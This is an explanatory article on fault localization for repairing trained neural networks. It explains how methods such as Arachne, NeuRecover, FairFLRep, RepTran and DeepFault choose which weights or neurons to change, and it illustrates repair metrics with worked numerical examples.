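# Fault localization for neural network repair: choosing which neurons, weights and layers to change

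## What does it take to repair a neural network, and why choose where to change it?

Neural network repair corrects a trained network by changing some of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, without training it again from scratch. Engineers use it when a network that mostly works breaks a requirement, such as when an image classifier labels cats as dogs or an aircraft controller advises the wrong turn. Most repair methods begin with fault localization, which scores or selects the parts of the network that the repair may change.

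Fault localization is a term from software debugging, where it means finding the lines of code that cause a bug. The analogy is loose because a network's misbehavior emerges from training rather than from a programmer's mistake, as Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) point out in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) add in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* that a wrong output may result from all the neurons in the network acting together, and that identifying every neuron as a cause is unlikely to help anyone fix it. Localization in a network is therefore something of a guess that changing the chosen weights will correct the failure with little harm to the network's other behavior.

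### Neurons, layers and training

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is called the neuron's activation. Most networks in the repair literature use the ReLU (rectified linear unit) activation function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 3 and −2 and no bias, inputs of 2 and 2 give a sum of 2, so it outputs 2. Inputs of 1 and 2 give a sum of −1, so it outputs 0.

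The first layer holds the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last holds the output. The layers between them are called hidden layers. A classifier has one output neuron per class, which gives that class's score, and the class with the best score is the network's answer.

ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, so a network built from it is linear in pieces. As long as the same neurons stay switched on, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and it bends only where a neuron switches on or off. These bends make repair hard. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) use a network with three hidden neurons to show that changing a single weight both alters the slope of one piece and moves the boundary where that piece begins.

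Training sets the weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and the gradient of the loss, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. Each training step moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

w ← w − α · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, w = 2. For an input of 3 it outputs 6, but the desired output is 5. With the squared error as the loss, L = (6 − 5)² = 1, and the gradient is 2 · (6 − 5) · 3 = 6. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes the weight to 1.94, the output to 5.82 and the loss to about 0.67. In a real network, the same rule changes every weight whose gradient is not zero and does not limit the change to one part of the network.

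### What the repaired network has to satisfy

A specification is the requirement the repaired network must meet. A failing input is one on which the network violates the specification, and a passing input is one on which the network meets it.

Some specifications are lists of requirements on particular inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur took SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights and biases, and restricted its output to nine classes. It classified 93.6% of ordinary validation images correctly, but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from a collection that image classifiers commonly get wrong. Their specification requires the true class of each of the 752 photographs to score higher than each of the other eight classes, which gives 6,016 inequalities. They can all be checked by running the network once on each photograph.

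Other specifications cover a whole region of inputs. *Prophecy* (2025), a paper on extracting formal properties from networks, writes them as A ⇒ B, meaning that for every input that satisfies A, the output satisfies B. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises the aircraft how to turn when another one, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing it with neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype, which has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and angle to the intruder,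 the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with a verifier, a program that either proves a property for the whole region or finds an input that violates it. Their eighth property applies to the network used when the previous advisory was weak left and loss of vertical separation is 100 seconds away. Its region contains every situation in which the intruder is within 60,760 feet, behind the aircraft and to its right, on nearly the same heading, with both flying at between 600 and 1,200 feet per second. In all these situations, the network should either declare the aircraft clear of conflict or keep advising weak left. The verifier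 found a situation in which it does neither, a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. This property has since become a regular target for repair methods. Testing cannot establish that a repair has succeeded, because the region contains infinitely many inputs.

A network can violate a property without being defective, so someone has to decide what the network should do before anyone can repair it. The second of the ten properties failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged the behavior acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

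Sun and colleagues also work with requirements on rates. One of their networks predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the specification allows the chance of a favorable prediction to differ between men and women by at most 1 percentage point. The trained network showed a gap of 1.30. Another requirement limits how often a backdoor works. A backdoor is a hidden pattern, planted through poisoned training data, that forces a chosen output whenever a trigger appears in the input. A network can violate a requirement on rates without any single prediction being wrong, so it is less clear which inputs count as failing.

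### Repair as an optimization problem

Meeting the specification is only half of the task, since a network that called every picture a cat would never mislabel a cat. The other half is to leave the remaining behavior alone. Sotoudeh and Thakur put the two together as a minimization. Write θ for the original weights and θ′ for the repaired ones:

minimize ‖θ′ − θ‖, subject to: the network with weights θ′ meets the specification

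The bars stand for a measure of size, such as the sum of all the changes or the largest single change. Sun and colleagues instead define the quantity to minimize as the probability that the old and new networks disagree on an input, which is closer to what a user cares about. The effect of a weight change depends on the activations that the weight carries. A tiny change can flip many answers if the activation is large, and even a big change may flip none if the weight carries the output of a neuron that almost never switches on. The size of the weight change is a popular proxy for the change in behavior because it is easy to compute.

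In practice Sun and colleagues measure disagreement by the difference in accuracy, which is a weak substitute because gains and losses cancel. In an experiment reported in *NeuRecover*, Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes, then retrained it from the start with additional data that included inputs it had got wrong. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images rose only from 74.6% to 76.0%, but about 970 images went from wrong to right and about 825 from right to wrong. This is a severe case (the same kind of network trained on traffic signs lost only 1.1% of its correct answers), but an engineer who had examined the old network's failures one by one for a safety case would have to start over.

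Retraining has other drawbacks. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that it can take days or weeks and that the original training data may be private, deleted or lost. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of new examples, avoids both problems but raises the risk that the network forgets what it had learned. Retraining and fine-tuning are both global edits, meaning they can change every weight. A localized edit changes only selected weights or neurons, or a single layer, and there are three reasons to prefer it.

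One reason to choose where to change a network is the number of weights. Even simple networks have thousands, and Sohn and colleagues think it would take too much computation to adjust them all by search, which means trying many candidate settings and keeping the better ones. Since then, the number of weights has grown further beyond what search can handle. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) repairs a Vision Transformer, an image classifier that uses the same underlying architecture as large language models. A single block of the part it targets contains about 4.7 million weights. *RepTran* selects 472 of them, one in ten thousand, and searches over those.

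Another reason to choose where to change a network is that doing so may cause less damage. A weight that leads into the output neuron for "cat" affects only the "cat" score, so changing it leaves a picture's label alone if "cat" isn't the top score before or after the change. Sohn and colleagues saw roughly this when they repaired a classifier that mistook cats for dogs. The repaired classifier recognized more cats but misclassified some dogs it had previously recognized, and its results for the other classes changed little. However, passing inputs use the same weights as failing ones, so limiting which weights change protects the passing inputs only if they depend less on the chosen weights. Ishimoto and colleagues found that changing weights with enough influence to correct many failures also tends to break more correct answers.

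Finally, limiting which weights may change can make the repair easier to compute. When every weight is free, the output is a nonlinear function of the weights, because weights in successive layers multiply one another and neurons switch on and off. But if only the weights of a linear last layer may change, the requirement on each listed input becomes a few linear inequalities, which standard solvers handle well.

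If only the chosen weights can change, a repair may not exist. A choice is feasible if some setting of those weights meets the whole specification. With the 752 photographs as the specification, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method found a repair in seven of SqueezeNet's ten adjustable layers, proved that two others have no repair of the kind it searches for, and ran out of time on the remaining one.

### How researchers measure a repair

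A repair method is given a repair set, which consists of the inputs or regions it must get right. Five measures describe the results on this set and elsewhere.

| Measure | What it records | On which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | Share that the repaired network gets right | Failing inputs |
| Break rate | Share that the repaired network gets wrong | Passing inputs |
| Negative flip rate | Share that was right before repair and is wrong after it | All test inputs |
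| Drawdown | Accuracy before repair minus accuracy after it | Inputs unrelated to the repair set |
| Generalization | Accuracy after repair minus accuracy before it | Inputs that resemble the repair set but were not in it |

In Tokui and colleagues' experiment, retraining fixed 970 of the 2,542 images the network had misclassified, a repair rate of 38%. It also caused the network to misclassify 825 of the 7,458 images it had previously got right, a break rate of 11%. The negative flip rate divides the same 825 by all 10,000 images, which gives 8%. It equals the break rate times the accuracy before repair, so the two rates are closer when the original network was more accurate.

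Repair rate and break rate can't be compared directly because they have very different denominators. Before repair, one of Tokui and colleagues' traffic-sign classifiers got 12,156 test images right and 474 wrong. Breaking 1% of the passing images loses about 122 correct answers, while repairing 1% of the failing images gains about 5. A break rate of 1% therefore cancels out a repair rate of nearly 26%.

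The source of the inputs also matters. Sohn and colleagues computed both rates for their method, Arachne, on the same inputs they had given it for the repair: between one and five failing inputs and 200 passing ones. Tokui and colleagues and Ishimoto and colleagues use test inputs that were not used in the repair, which is a harder and more informative test. However, in some of the test cases of Ishimoto and colleagues, only eight test images show the targeted error, so a single image changes the repair rate by 12.5 percentage points. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, a large comparison by You, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives a formula that divides the repaired inputs by all test inputs, but reports a repair rate of 27.3% for a digit classifier that was initially wrong on only 2.1% of its inputs. That figure makes sense only as a share of the failing inputs,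 and the paper's other repair rates are best read the same way.

Drawdown and generalization, two measures from Sotoudeh and Thakur, are differences in accuracy, in percentage points. In one of their experiments, the repair set was 100 lines, each running from a clean image of a handwritten digit to the same image under fog, and the repaired network had to classify every point on each line correctly. Repairing the last layer raised accuracy on 10,000 other foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5%, a generalization of 46 points. Accuracy on clean digits fell by 5.9 points, which is the drawdown. Drawdown is a net figure, so, like accuracy, it can hide newly misclassified inputs when the repair corrects others. It is negative if the repair corrects more inputs than it breaks.

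When a specification covers a region of inputs, researchers often sample inputs from that region and report the share that violates the property. Sun and colleagues call this share the violation rate and count a safety repair as successful once it is below a threshold. A low rate on a sample is good evidence that violations have become rare, but it cannot show that none remain.

### A small example, and three decisions

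One example small enough to work by hand will serve to compare the methods. Three neurons in the last hidden layer have activations h1, h2 and h3, and the network computes a score from them:

s = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + w3·h3, with weights (w1, w2, w3) = (1, −3, 4)

A positive s means class A. The failing input belongs to class A and produces the activations (2, 1, 0), so s = 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, when it should be positive. The passing input does not belong to class A and produces the activations (3, 4, 2), so s = 3 − 12 + 8 = −1, which is correct. A repair must make s positive for the failing input and keep it negative for the passing input.

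Designing a repair method involves three decisions. The first is which layer to change. Sohn and colleagues consider only the weights that lead into the output layer, Tokui and colleagues consider all fully connected layers (those in which every neuron receives input from every neuron of the layer before), and Sun and colleagues consider every hidden neuron. The second is which neurons or weights to change within that range, based on a score computed from gradients, activations or a neuron's causal effect on the failure. Sotoudeh and Thakur skip this step and let the whole layer change. The third is how to change the selected weights, which can be done by searching through candidate values, training further, or using a solver to find values that satisfy a set of inequalities.

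## How do gradients single out the weights to change?

Training uses the gradient of the loss to set how much each weight changes. A repair method can also use it to choose which weights to change, by computing the gradient on the failing inputs and selecting the weights where it is largest. Sohn and colleagues built Arachne on this idea, combining the gradient with a second score called forward impact. Several later methods use the same two scores.

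### Two scores for each weight

The first version of Arachne scores only the weights that lead into the output layer. Take the weight w_ij from neuron i of the last hidden layer, which has activation h_i, to output neuron j, which computes the sum o_j. The gradient of the loss L for this weight is a product:

∂L/∂w_ij = ∂L/∂o_j · h_i

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the network's scores are turned into probabilities, and the first factor is the probability of class j, minus 1 if j is the true class. Suppose the input is a picture of a cat, and the network's output is 60% "dog", 30% "cat" and 10% for the other classes combined. The factor is 0.6 for the "dog" output, −0.7 for the "cat" output and at most 0.1 for any other. The largest gradients are therefore on weights from very active hidden neurons to the "cat" and "dog" outputs. This helps explain why Arachne's repair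 of cats mistaken for dogs had little effect on the other classes.

Arachne sorts the weights by gradient and keeps the top 20 for each failing input, so five failing inputs give 100 candidates. For each candidate it then computes the forward impact, w_ij · h_i, which is the amount the weight currently adds to the output neuron's sum. The gradient of a last-layer weight reflects what a small change would do and depends on the weight's current value only through the network's output, while forward impact grows with the size of the weight.

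Sohn and colleagues want weights that score high on both, so Arachne selects the Pareto front, the set of weights that no other weight beats on both scores at once. They avoid adding the scores together because the most influential weight is not necessarily the one responsible for the failure.

If the loss in the three-weight example falls by 1 whenever the score s rises by 1, the gradients on the failing input have the same sizes as that input's activations.

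| Weight | Value | Activation on the failing input | Size of gradient | Size of forward impact | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| w2 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| w3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

w1 has the larger gradient and w2 the larger forward impact, so neither beats the other on both. w3 loses to both and drops out, although it is the largest of the three weights. The table uses sizes, whereas the paper defines forward impact as the plain product. With its sign, w2 would score −3 and only w1 would remain. Size makes more sense here, because w2's contribution of −3 is what pushes s below zero.

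A Pareto front can use two scores measured in different units without converting one into the other, but the engineer can't control how many weights it selects. In Arachne's runs with five failing inputs, the front held between 4.2 and 5.6 weights on average. Two scores that ranked 100 candidates independently of each other would produce a front of about the same size, since its expected size is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. The small count is therefore not evidence that only five weights matter.

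Over 30 runs with five failing inputs of the same type (cats mistaken for dogs, for example), Arachne selected a total of between 52 and 86 different weights, depending on the network and the error. With failing inputs of mixed types, it selected between 101 and 150. Thirty runs of about five weights each would give about 150 if they never overlapped, so similar failures do lead to overlapping sets of weights. Some of this overlap follows directly from the gradient formula, which favors the same two output neurons whenever the same two classes are confused.

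### The first test against random choice

To test whether localization helps, Sohn and colleagues trained three image classifiers, one each on Fashion-MNIST (small gray pictures of clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10. They stopped training early, with accuracy between 85% and 87%, to leave plenty of failures to repair. Each run used one misclassified training image and 200 correctly classified ones. A run succeeded if the repaired classifier classified all 201 images correctly.

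Over 30 runs per network, Arachne succeeded in 20% of runs on Fashion-MNIST, 63% on GTSRB and 37% on CIFAR-10. Selecting weights by gradient alone did worse, with 27% on GTSRB and 20% on CIFAR-10, and random selection never succeeded.

However, the comparison was uneven. The gradient-only and random methods received one weight per failing input, which meant a single weight in this test, while Arachne could use its whole front. The last layer has 40,960 weights in the CIFAR-10 network and 176,128 in the GTSRB network, so a single weight drawn at random will rarely determine how the network classifies a given image. The test shows that one arbitrary weight is not enough, but it doesn't show that the two scores find the right weights.

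Average test accuracy after repair was slightly higher with gradients alone than with full localization, by 0.15 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 0.01 points on the other two. Sohn and colleagues suggest that the gradient identifies the weights that reduce the overall loss most, whereas forward impact adds weights that directly affect the failing input's result, and changing those can disturb other inputs. But the gradients in this test came from a single failing image, so they carried no direct information about the overall loss. The number of weights is a simpler explanation, since a search that can change only one weight can do less damage, though it also repairs less.

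### Sparing the weights that passing inputs need

The first version of Arachne uses passing inputs when it searches for new weight values, but not when it chooses which weights to change, so it may choose a weight that many correct answers depend on. Tokui and colleagues blame this for the new errors that Arachne introduces, and Arachne's developers changed the localization when they revised the method.

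In the journal version, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2023), in *Arachne*, divide each score on the failing inputs by the same score on an equal number of randomly drawn passing inputs:

gradient score = |gradient on failing inputs| / (1 + |gradient on passing inputs|)

forward score = forward impact on failing inputs / (1 + forward impact on passing inputs)

The 1 prevents division by zero. This version also scores weights in earlier layers, so forward impact becomes the weight's share of the receiving neuron's sum, multiplied by the gradient of the network's output with respect to that neuron. It computes the Pareto front over all the scored weights, without an initial cut, and uses a different search method, differential evolution, to find the new values.

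In the three-weight example, the passing input has activations (3, 4, 2) and its forward impacts have sizes 3, 12 and 8. The total is −1 for both inputs, so dividing by it to get shares changes only the signs. w1 scores 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5 on both measures, and w2 scores 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for gradient and 3/(1 + 12) ≈ 0.23 for forward impact. w1 now beats w2 on both, so it forms the front alone. The ratio makes the selection safer by excluding w2, on which the passing input depends heavily, but it leaves too few weights for a repair. Correcting the failing input requires w1 to exceed 1.5, and keeping the passing input correct requires it to stay below 1.33.

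The 1 in the denominator also weakens the contrast when the scores are small. A weight with a gradient of 0.02 on failing inputs scores 0.0200 if its gradient on passing inputs is zero and 0.0198 if that gradient is 0.01. Gradients on passing inputs tend to be small in a well-trained network, because the network already gives the true class a probability close to 1. The ranking is then nearly the same as it would be without the passing inputs.

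Sohn and colleagues first tested the new localization on planted faults. They added noise to a randomly chosen weight until at least 0.1% of the network's test predictions changed, then checked how high each method ranked that weight. Their measure was ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that the altered weight ranks above another weight picked at random. Ranking by the combined scores gave an AUC of 0.995 on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, compared with 0.924 and 0.988 for the gradient alone. Both methods were almost perfect on GTSRB.

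These figures are less impressive than they look. The Fashion-MNIST network has 79,400 weights, so even at a value of 0.995, about 400 weights rank above the altered one on average, and Arachne selects only about eight. Sohn and colleagues also planted faults only in weights with above-average gradients, which favors any gradient-based score. They acknowledge that natural failures involve many weights acting together.

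The second test used natural failures, and every method got 12 weights for CIFAR-10, 8 for Fashion-MNIST and 14 for GTSRB. Each run targeted a random tenth of the misclassified test images for repair. The table gives averages over 30 runs, and the last number in each cell is the net change in the number of correct test answers.

| Network | Both scores | Gradient alone | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
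| CIFAR-10 | 10.8% repaired, 3.1% broken, −14.4 | 13.6% repaired, 5.9% broken, −103.4 | 1.7% repaired, 0.1% broken, +9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.7% repaired, 0.7% broken, −17.2 | 9.5% repaired, 0.8% broken, −20.0 | 5.4% repaired, 0.3% broken, −6.2 |
| GTSRB | 13.0% repaired, 0.7% broken, +7.5 | 10.7% repaired, 0.8% broken, −8.1 | 0.9% repaired, 0.0% broken, +4.8 |

(The paper's text gives the first break rate as 0.31%, but only the 3.1% in its table fits the net loss of 14 images.)

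When the same number of weights is selected, using gradients alone reduces accuracy more than using both scores, the reverse of the 2019 result. Sohn and colleagues suspect that gradients select weights with little forward impact, which the search then has to change drastically. This explanation is doubtful, because a given change to a weight shifts the receiving neuron's sum by the same amount whatever the weight's current value. The advantage of the combined scores is large only on CIFAR-10. Random selection repaired very little on two of the networks, but on Fashion-MNIST it repaired more than half as many images as the full method, and it had the best net result on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The scores clearly identify weights that can change the network's answers, but the evidence that they avoid side effects is weaker.

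NeuRecover, the method of Tokui and colleagues, gets its contrast by comparing the finished network with a copy saved earlier in training. In their experiments, the copy was saved one epoch (one pass through the training data) before the end. They call inputs regressed data if only the earlier copy classified them correctly, and improved data if only the finished network does. They assume that an error is easier to undo if the network once got the input right.

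NeuRecover ranks the weights in all fully connected layers in five ways: by how much they changed between the two copies, by gradient and by forward impact on the regressed data, and by gradient and by forward impact on the improved data. It takes the same number of weights from the top of each ranking and combines the five sets:

selected = (B_reg ∩ F_reg) ∩ W_diff \ (B_imp ∩ F_imp)

B marks the sets of weights ranked by gradient (the backward pass), F marks those ranked by forward impact, and W_diff is the set of weights that changed most. The sign ∩ keeps only weights in both sets, and \ removes the weights in the set that follows. A selected weight must therefore matter to the regressed data on both scores, have changed a lot recently, and must not matter to the improved data on both scores.

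Suppose that in the three-weight example the failing input is regressed, the passing input is improved, w1 and w2 changed most, and each set holds two weights. B_reg and F_reg both contain w1 and w2. On the improved input, w1 and w2 have the largest gradients, and w2 and w3 have the largest forward impacts. The formula removes w2 because it is in both of these sets, which leaves w1, the weight that Arachne's ratio also selects. If each set held only one weight, B_reg would be {w1} and F_reg would be {w2}, so the formula would select no weights to repair. A Pareto front always contains at least one weight, but it can include weights that score high on only one measure.

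Tokui and colleagues report that, in tests on the same three data sets, NeuRecover often caused fewer than a quarter as many regressions as Arachne, and in some cases a tenth. When the task was to fix one specific type of failure, regressions stayed below 2%. NeuRecover also modifies Arachne's search, so these gains do not all come from the choice of weights. The method needs a saved copy of the network from earlier in training, which someone who downloads a finished network is unlikely to have. The localization does not use failing inputs that the earlier copy also misclassifies.

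For fairness requirements, Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025), in *FairFLRep*, adapt Arachne's last-layer scores. Suppose a classifier predicts gender from photographs and makes more mistakes on women. FairFLRep computes a score g for each weight on four sets of photographs and combines them as follows:

score = W_neg · g(misclassified women) / (1 + g(misclassified men)) − W_pos · g(correctly classified women) / (1 + g(correctly classified men))

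It does this once with g as the gradient and once with g as the forward impact, then takes the Pareto front of the two results. The first term favors weights more involved in errors on women than in errors on men, and the second penalizes weights that support correct answers for women.

The factors W_neg and W_pos measure how unequally the network performs across groups. Openja and colleagues derive them from expected and observed probabilities, but both factors reduce to simple ratios. W_neg is the error rate for women divided by the error rate for men, and W_pos is the accuracy for men divided by the accuracy for women. In their example, the network misclassifies three of five women and one of five men, so W_neg is 60% / 20% = 3 and W_pos is 80% / 40% = 2. When the network predicts something other than the protected attribute, such as gender when the concern is race, the formula instead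 compares racial groups within each predicted class.

Openja and colleagues tested FairFLRep on four sets of face images and four sets of tabular data. They report that it improved fairness more consistently than existing methods, including Arachne, while preserving accuracy. They also found that accounting for fairness mattered both in choosing the weights and in searching for their new values.

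### More weights, and a transformer

A Pareto front grows very slowly with the number of candidates. If the two scores were independent, the front would hold about 5 of 100 candidates and only about 16 of 4.7 million. This is a problem in large networks, where so few weights may not be enough to change the output.

Ishimoto and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied Arachne to a Vision Transformer. Each of the model's 12 blocks contains a feed-forward network, two fully connected layers that expand 768 values to 3,072 middle neurons and then reduce them back to 768. The researchers targeted the feed-forward network in the last block, where Arachne selected only 11 weights on average. Their method, RepTran, published in July 2026, drops the Pareto front and selects a fixed number of weights from the top of a single ranking.

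RepTran's ranking combines two scores. The bidirectional score is Arachne's pair, gradient and forward impact. The neuron score is new and rates each of the 3,072 middle neurons as the product of two quantities, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- MisAct is the neuron's average activation on the failing inputs.
- VDiff measures how differently the neuron varies on passing and failing inputs. For each group of inputs, RepTran adds up the neuron's variance (how much its activation changes from input to input) and the sizes of its covariances with the other middle neurons (how closely their activations change together). VDiff is the difference between the two totals, ignoring its sign.

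Every weight in the feed-forward network leads into or out of exactly one middle neuron. RepTran multiplies the weight's gradient and forward impact by that neuron's score, rescales both products and takes a weighted average:

suspiciousness = p · (forward impact × neuron score) + (1 − p) · (gradient × neuron score)

With p = 0.5 as the standard setting, RepTran selects the 472 highest-ranked weights.

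Ishimoto and colleagues built 18 benchmarks from two image collections, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Each benchmark targets one kind of error: one particular class mistaken for another, images wrongly assigned to a class, or images of a class that the network misses. The repair sets contained 14 to 56 failing images. On separate test images, RepTran repaired 74.7% of the targeted errors on average, compared with 17.1% for Arachne, 8.3% for 472 randomly chosen weights and 0.5% for 11. RepTran's results ranged from 14.4% on one Tiny-ImageNet benchmark to 95.2% on one from CIFAR-100.

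RepTran also broke more correct answers than Arachne, an average of 1.5% compared with 0.2%. In the benchmark with the best repair rate, it corrected 20 of 21 targeted test images but made the network misclassify about 82 of the roughly 9,100 images it had classified correctly. Such a repair makes sense only if the targeted error is much worse than an ordinary mistake.

Most of RepTran's lead over Arachne comes from the number of weights it selects. Ishimoto and colleagues showed this with a variant called ArachneW, which ranks weights by the average of gradient and forward impact and selects as many as RepTran does. The next table gives the harmonic mean of the repair rate and the share of passing inputs that still pass after repair. This mean is high only if both are high.

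| Weights changed | CIFAR-100: RepTran | CIFAR-100: ArachneW | CIFAR-100: random | Tiny-ImageNet: RepTran | Tiny-ImageNet: ArachneW | Tiny-ImageNet: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.494 | 0.263 | 0.017 | 0.430 | 0.313 | 0.005 |
| 236 | 0.910 | 0.853 | 0.097 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.118 |
| 472 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.141 | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 944 | 0.909 | 0.921 | 0.254 | 0.819 | 0.822 | 0.276 |

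RepTran's neuron score helps most when only 11 weights are selected. RepTran and ArachneW are nearly level at 472 weights, and ArachneW is slightly ahead at 944. RepTran's advantage in repair rate was statistically significant in only one of eight comparisons, the one with 11 weights on CIFAR-100. Both methods beat random selection by a wide margin at every size, which is much better evidence for gradient-based localization than the single-weight test of 2019.

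However, the two methods mostly choose different weights. Ishimoto and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of shared weights divided by the number that either method selected, and the median was 0.13. At that overlap, two sets of 472 weights share about 109. The sets still repair about equally well, so neither can be the one correct location of the fault. The balance between the scores also seems unimportant, since changing p from 0.1 (mostly gradients) to 0.9 (mostly forward impact) made no significant difference to repair or break rates.

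### What gradients miss

A gradient describes the effect of small changes to the current weights, but a repair may need larger ones. Suppose s is −1 and must become positive, and one hidden neuron has a sum of 0.1 and feeds into s with a weight of −5. Lowering the neuron's sum raises s at a rate of 5 per unit, so the weights leading into the neuron may have large gradients. But once the sum has fallen by 0.1, the neuron outputs zero and lowering the sum further has no effect. This can raise s by at most 0.5, which is not enough. Detecting this limit requires running the network with a large change, as Sun and colleagues do when they force a neuron to fixed values and observe the result.

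The opposite error occurs with neurons that are already off. ReLU is flat below zero, so when a neuron's sum is negative, small changes to the weights leading into it have no effect, and the gradients of those weights are zero. The weights leading out of the neuron multiply an activation of zero, so their gradients and forward impacts are also zero. If a neuron is off on every failing input, the methods above give no basis for selecting the weights on either side of it. This problem is worst with a single failing input, as in the 2019 test, because a neuron that is off for one input is often on for another.

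In the three-weight example, w3 scored zero because the third neuron is off on the failing input. But since w3 is 4, s would become positive if changes to the weights leading into this neuron raised its activation to just over 0.25. Changing w3 itself can also help. Raising w1 to 2 corrects the failing input but breaks the passing one, whose score rises to 2. Lowering w3 from 4 to 2 brings that score back down to −2 and doesn't affect the failing input's score, because w3 contributes nothing to it. A weight can therefore be worth changing because the failing input does not use it, and scores that measure responsibility on failing inputs will miss it.

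## What does comparing neuron activity on passing and failing inputs reveal?

A repair method can also look for faults without gradients by recording which neurons are active when the network fails and which are active when it succeeds. It treats neurons that are active mostly during failures as possibly faulty. The idea comes from ordinary software, where it is one of the most studied ways to find bugs.

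### Counting in ordinary software

Spectrum-based fault localization ranks the parts of a program by how strongly their execution correlates with test failure. A tool runs the tests and records which blocks of code each test executes (the spectrum) and whether the test passes. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), which applies the technique to models that control robots, explains it with a small fee-calculating program with five tests, two of which fail.

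Tarantula, a popular formula, divides the share of failing tests that run a block by the sum of that share and the share of passing tests that run it. With two failing tests and three passing tests, a block that runs in both failing tests and one passing test scores 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. A block that runs in all five scores 0.5, and one that runs only in passing tests scores 0.

*On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes such formulas as widely used in automated program repair, but they are unreliable. In experiments in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026), the Ochiai formula ranked the faulty statement first in 49% of 1,720 cases where that statement belonged to the largest connected group of suspicious statements, but in 3% of 164 cases where it belonged to a smaller, separate group. The best predictor of whether the fault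 could be found was the number of statements tied with it. Statements that always run together have identical counts, so no such formula can separate them.

### From statements to neurons

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, carried the method over to neural networks by treating each hidden neuron like a statement. A neuron counts as active on an input if its activation is above a chosen threshold. DeepFault runs the network on a set of test inputs and keeps four counts for each neuron:

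- a_f and n_f are the numbers of failing inputs on which the neuron is active and not active.
- a_p and n_p are the same numbers for passing inputs.

It then applies one of three formulas from software debugging:

Tarantula = [a_f / (a_f + n_f)] / [a_f / (a_f + n_f) + a_p / (a_p + n_p)]

Ochiai = a_f / √((a_f + n_f) · (a_f + a_p))

D* = a_f³ / (a_p + n_f)

The exponent in D* is adjustable, and Eniser and colleagues set it to 3. Ochiai comes from a 1957 study of where flatfish live around Japan. These formulas measure how often two things occur together and contain nothing specific to programs or networks.

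Suppose a network fails on 20 inputs and passes on 100, and neuron A is active on 18 of the failing inputs and 30 of the passing ones. Its Tarantula score is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, its Ochiai score is 18 / √(20 · 48) ≈ 0.58, and its D* score is 18³ / (30 + 2) ≈ 182. The table compares neuron A with two other neurons, using invented counts for all three.

| Neuron | Active on failing inputs | Active on passing inputs | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
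|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 182 |
| B | 4 of 20 | 0 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 4 |
| C | 20 of 20 | 100 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 80 |

Tarantula ranks B first because B is never active on a passing input, although B is also inactive in 16 of the 20 failures. The other two formulas rank A first. D* also ranks C far above B, even though C is always active and so its activity can't help predict whether the network will fail.

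In the three-weight example, the first two neurons are active on both the failing and the passing input, so they tie under every formula. The third is active only on the passing input and scores zero, as its weight did when scored by gradients. Ties are also likely in real networks when neurons are active on nearly every input. DeepFault breaks ties by favoring neurons in layers closer to the output, on the grounds that later layers represent more meaningful features.

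### What DeepFault tested

DeepFault does not repair anything. Eniser and colleagues used the suspicious neurons to generate new failing inputs and left repair to future work. (GenMuNN, one of the repair methods that You and colleagues compare, later combined spectrum scores with mutation, meaning random changes to weights.)

DeepFault starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and computes the gradient of each suspicious neuron's activation with respect to each pixel. It averages these gradients over the suspicious neurons and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activations, by at most 10% of the pixel range. Eniser and colleagues reasoned that if these neurons are responsible for failures, raising their activations should cause more errors than doing the same for random neurons. They drew the random neurons from the layers in proportions similar to those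 of the suspicious neurons, so that depth alone would not explain a difference.

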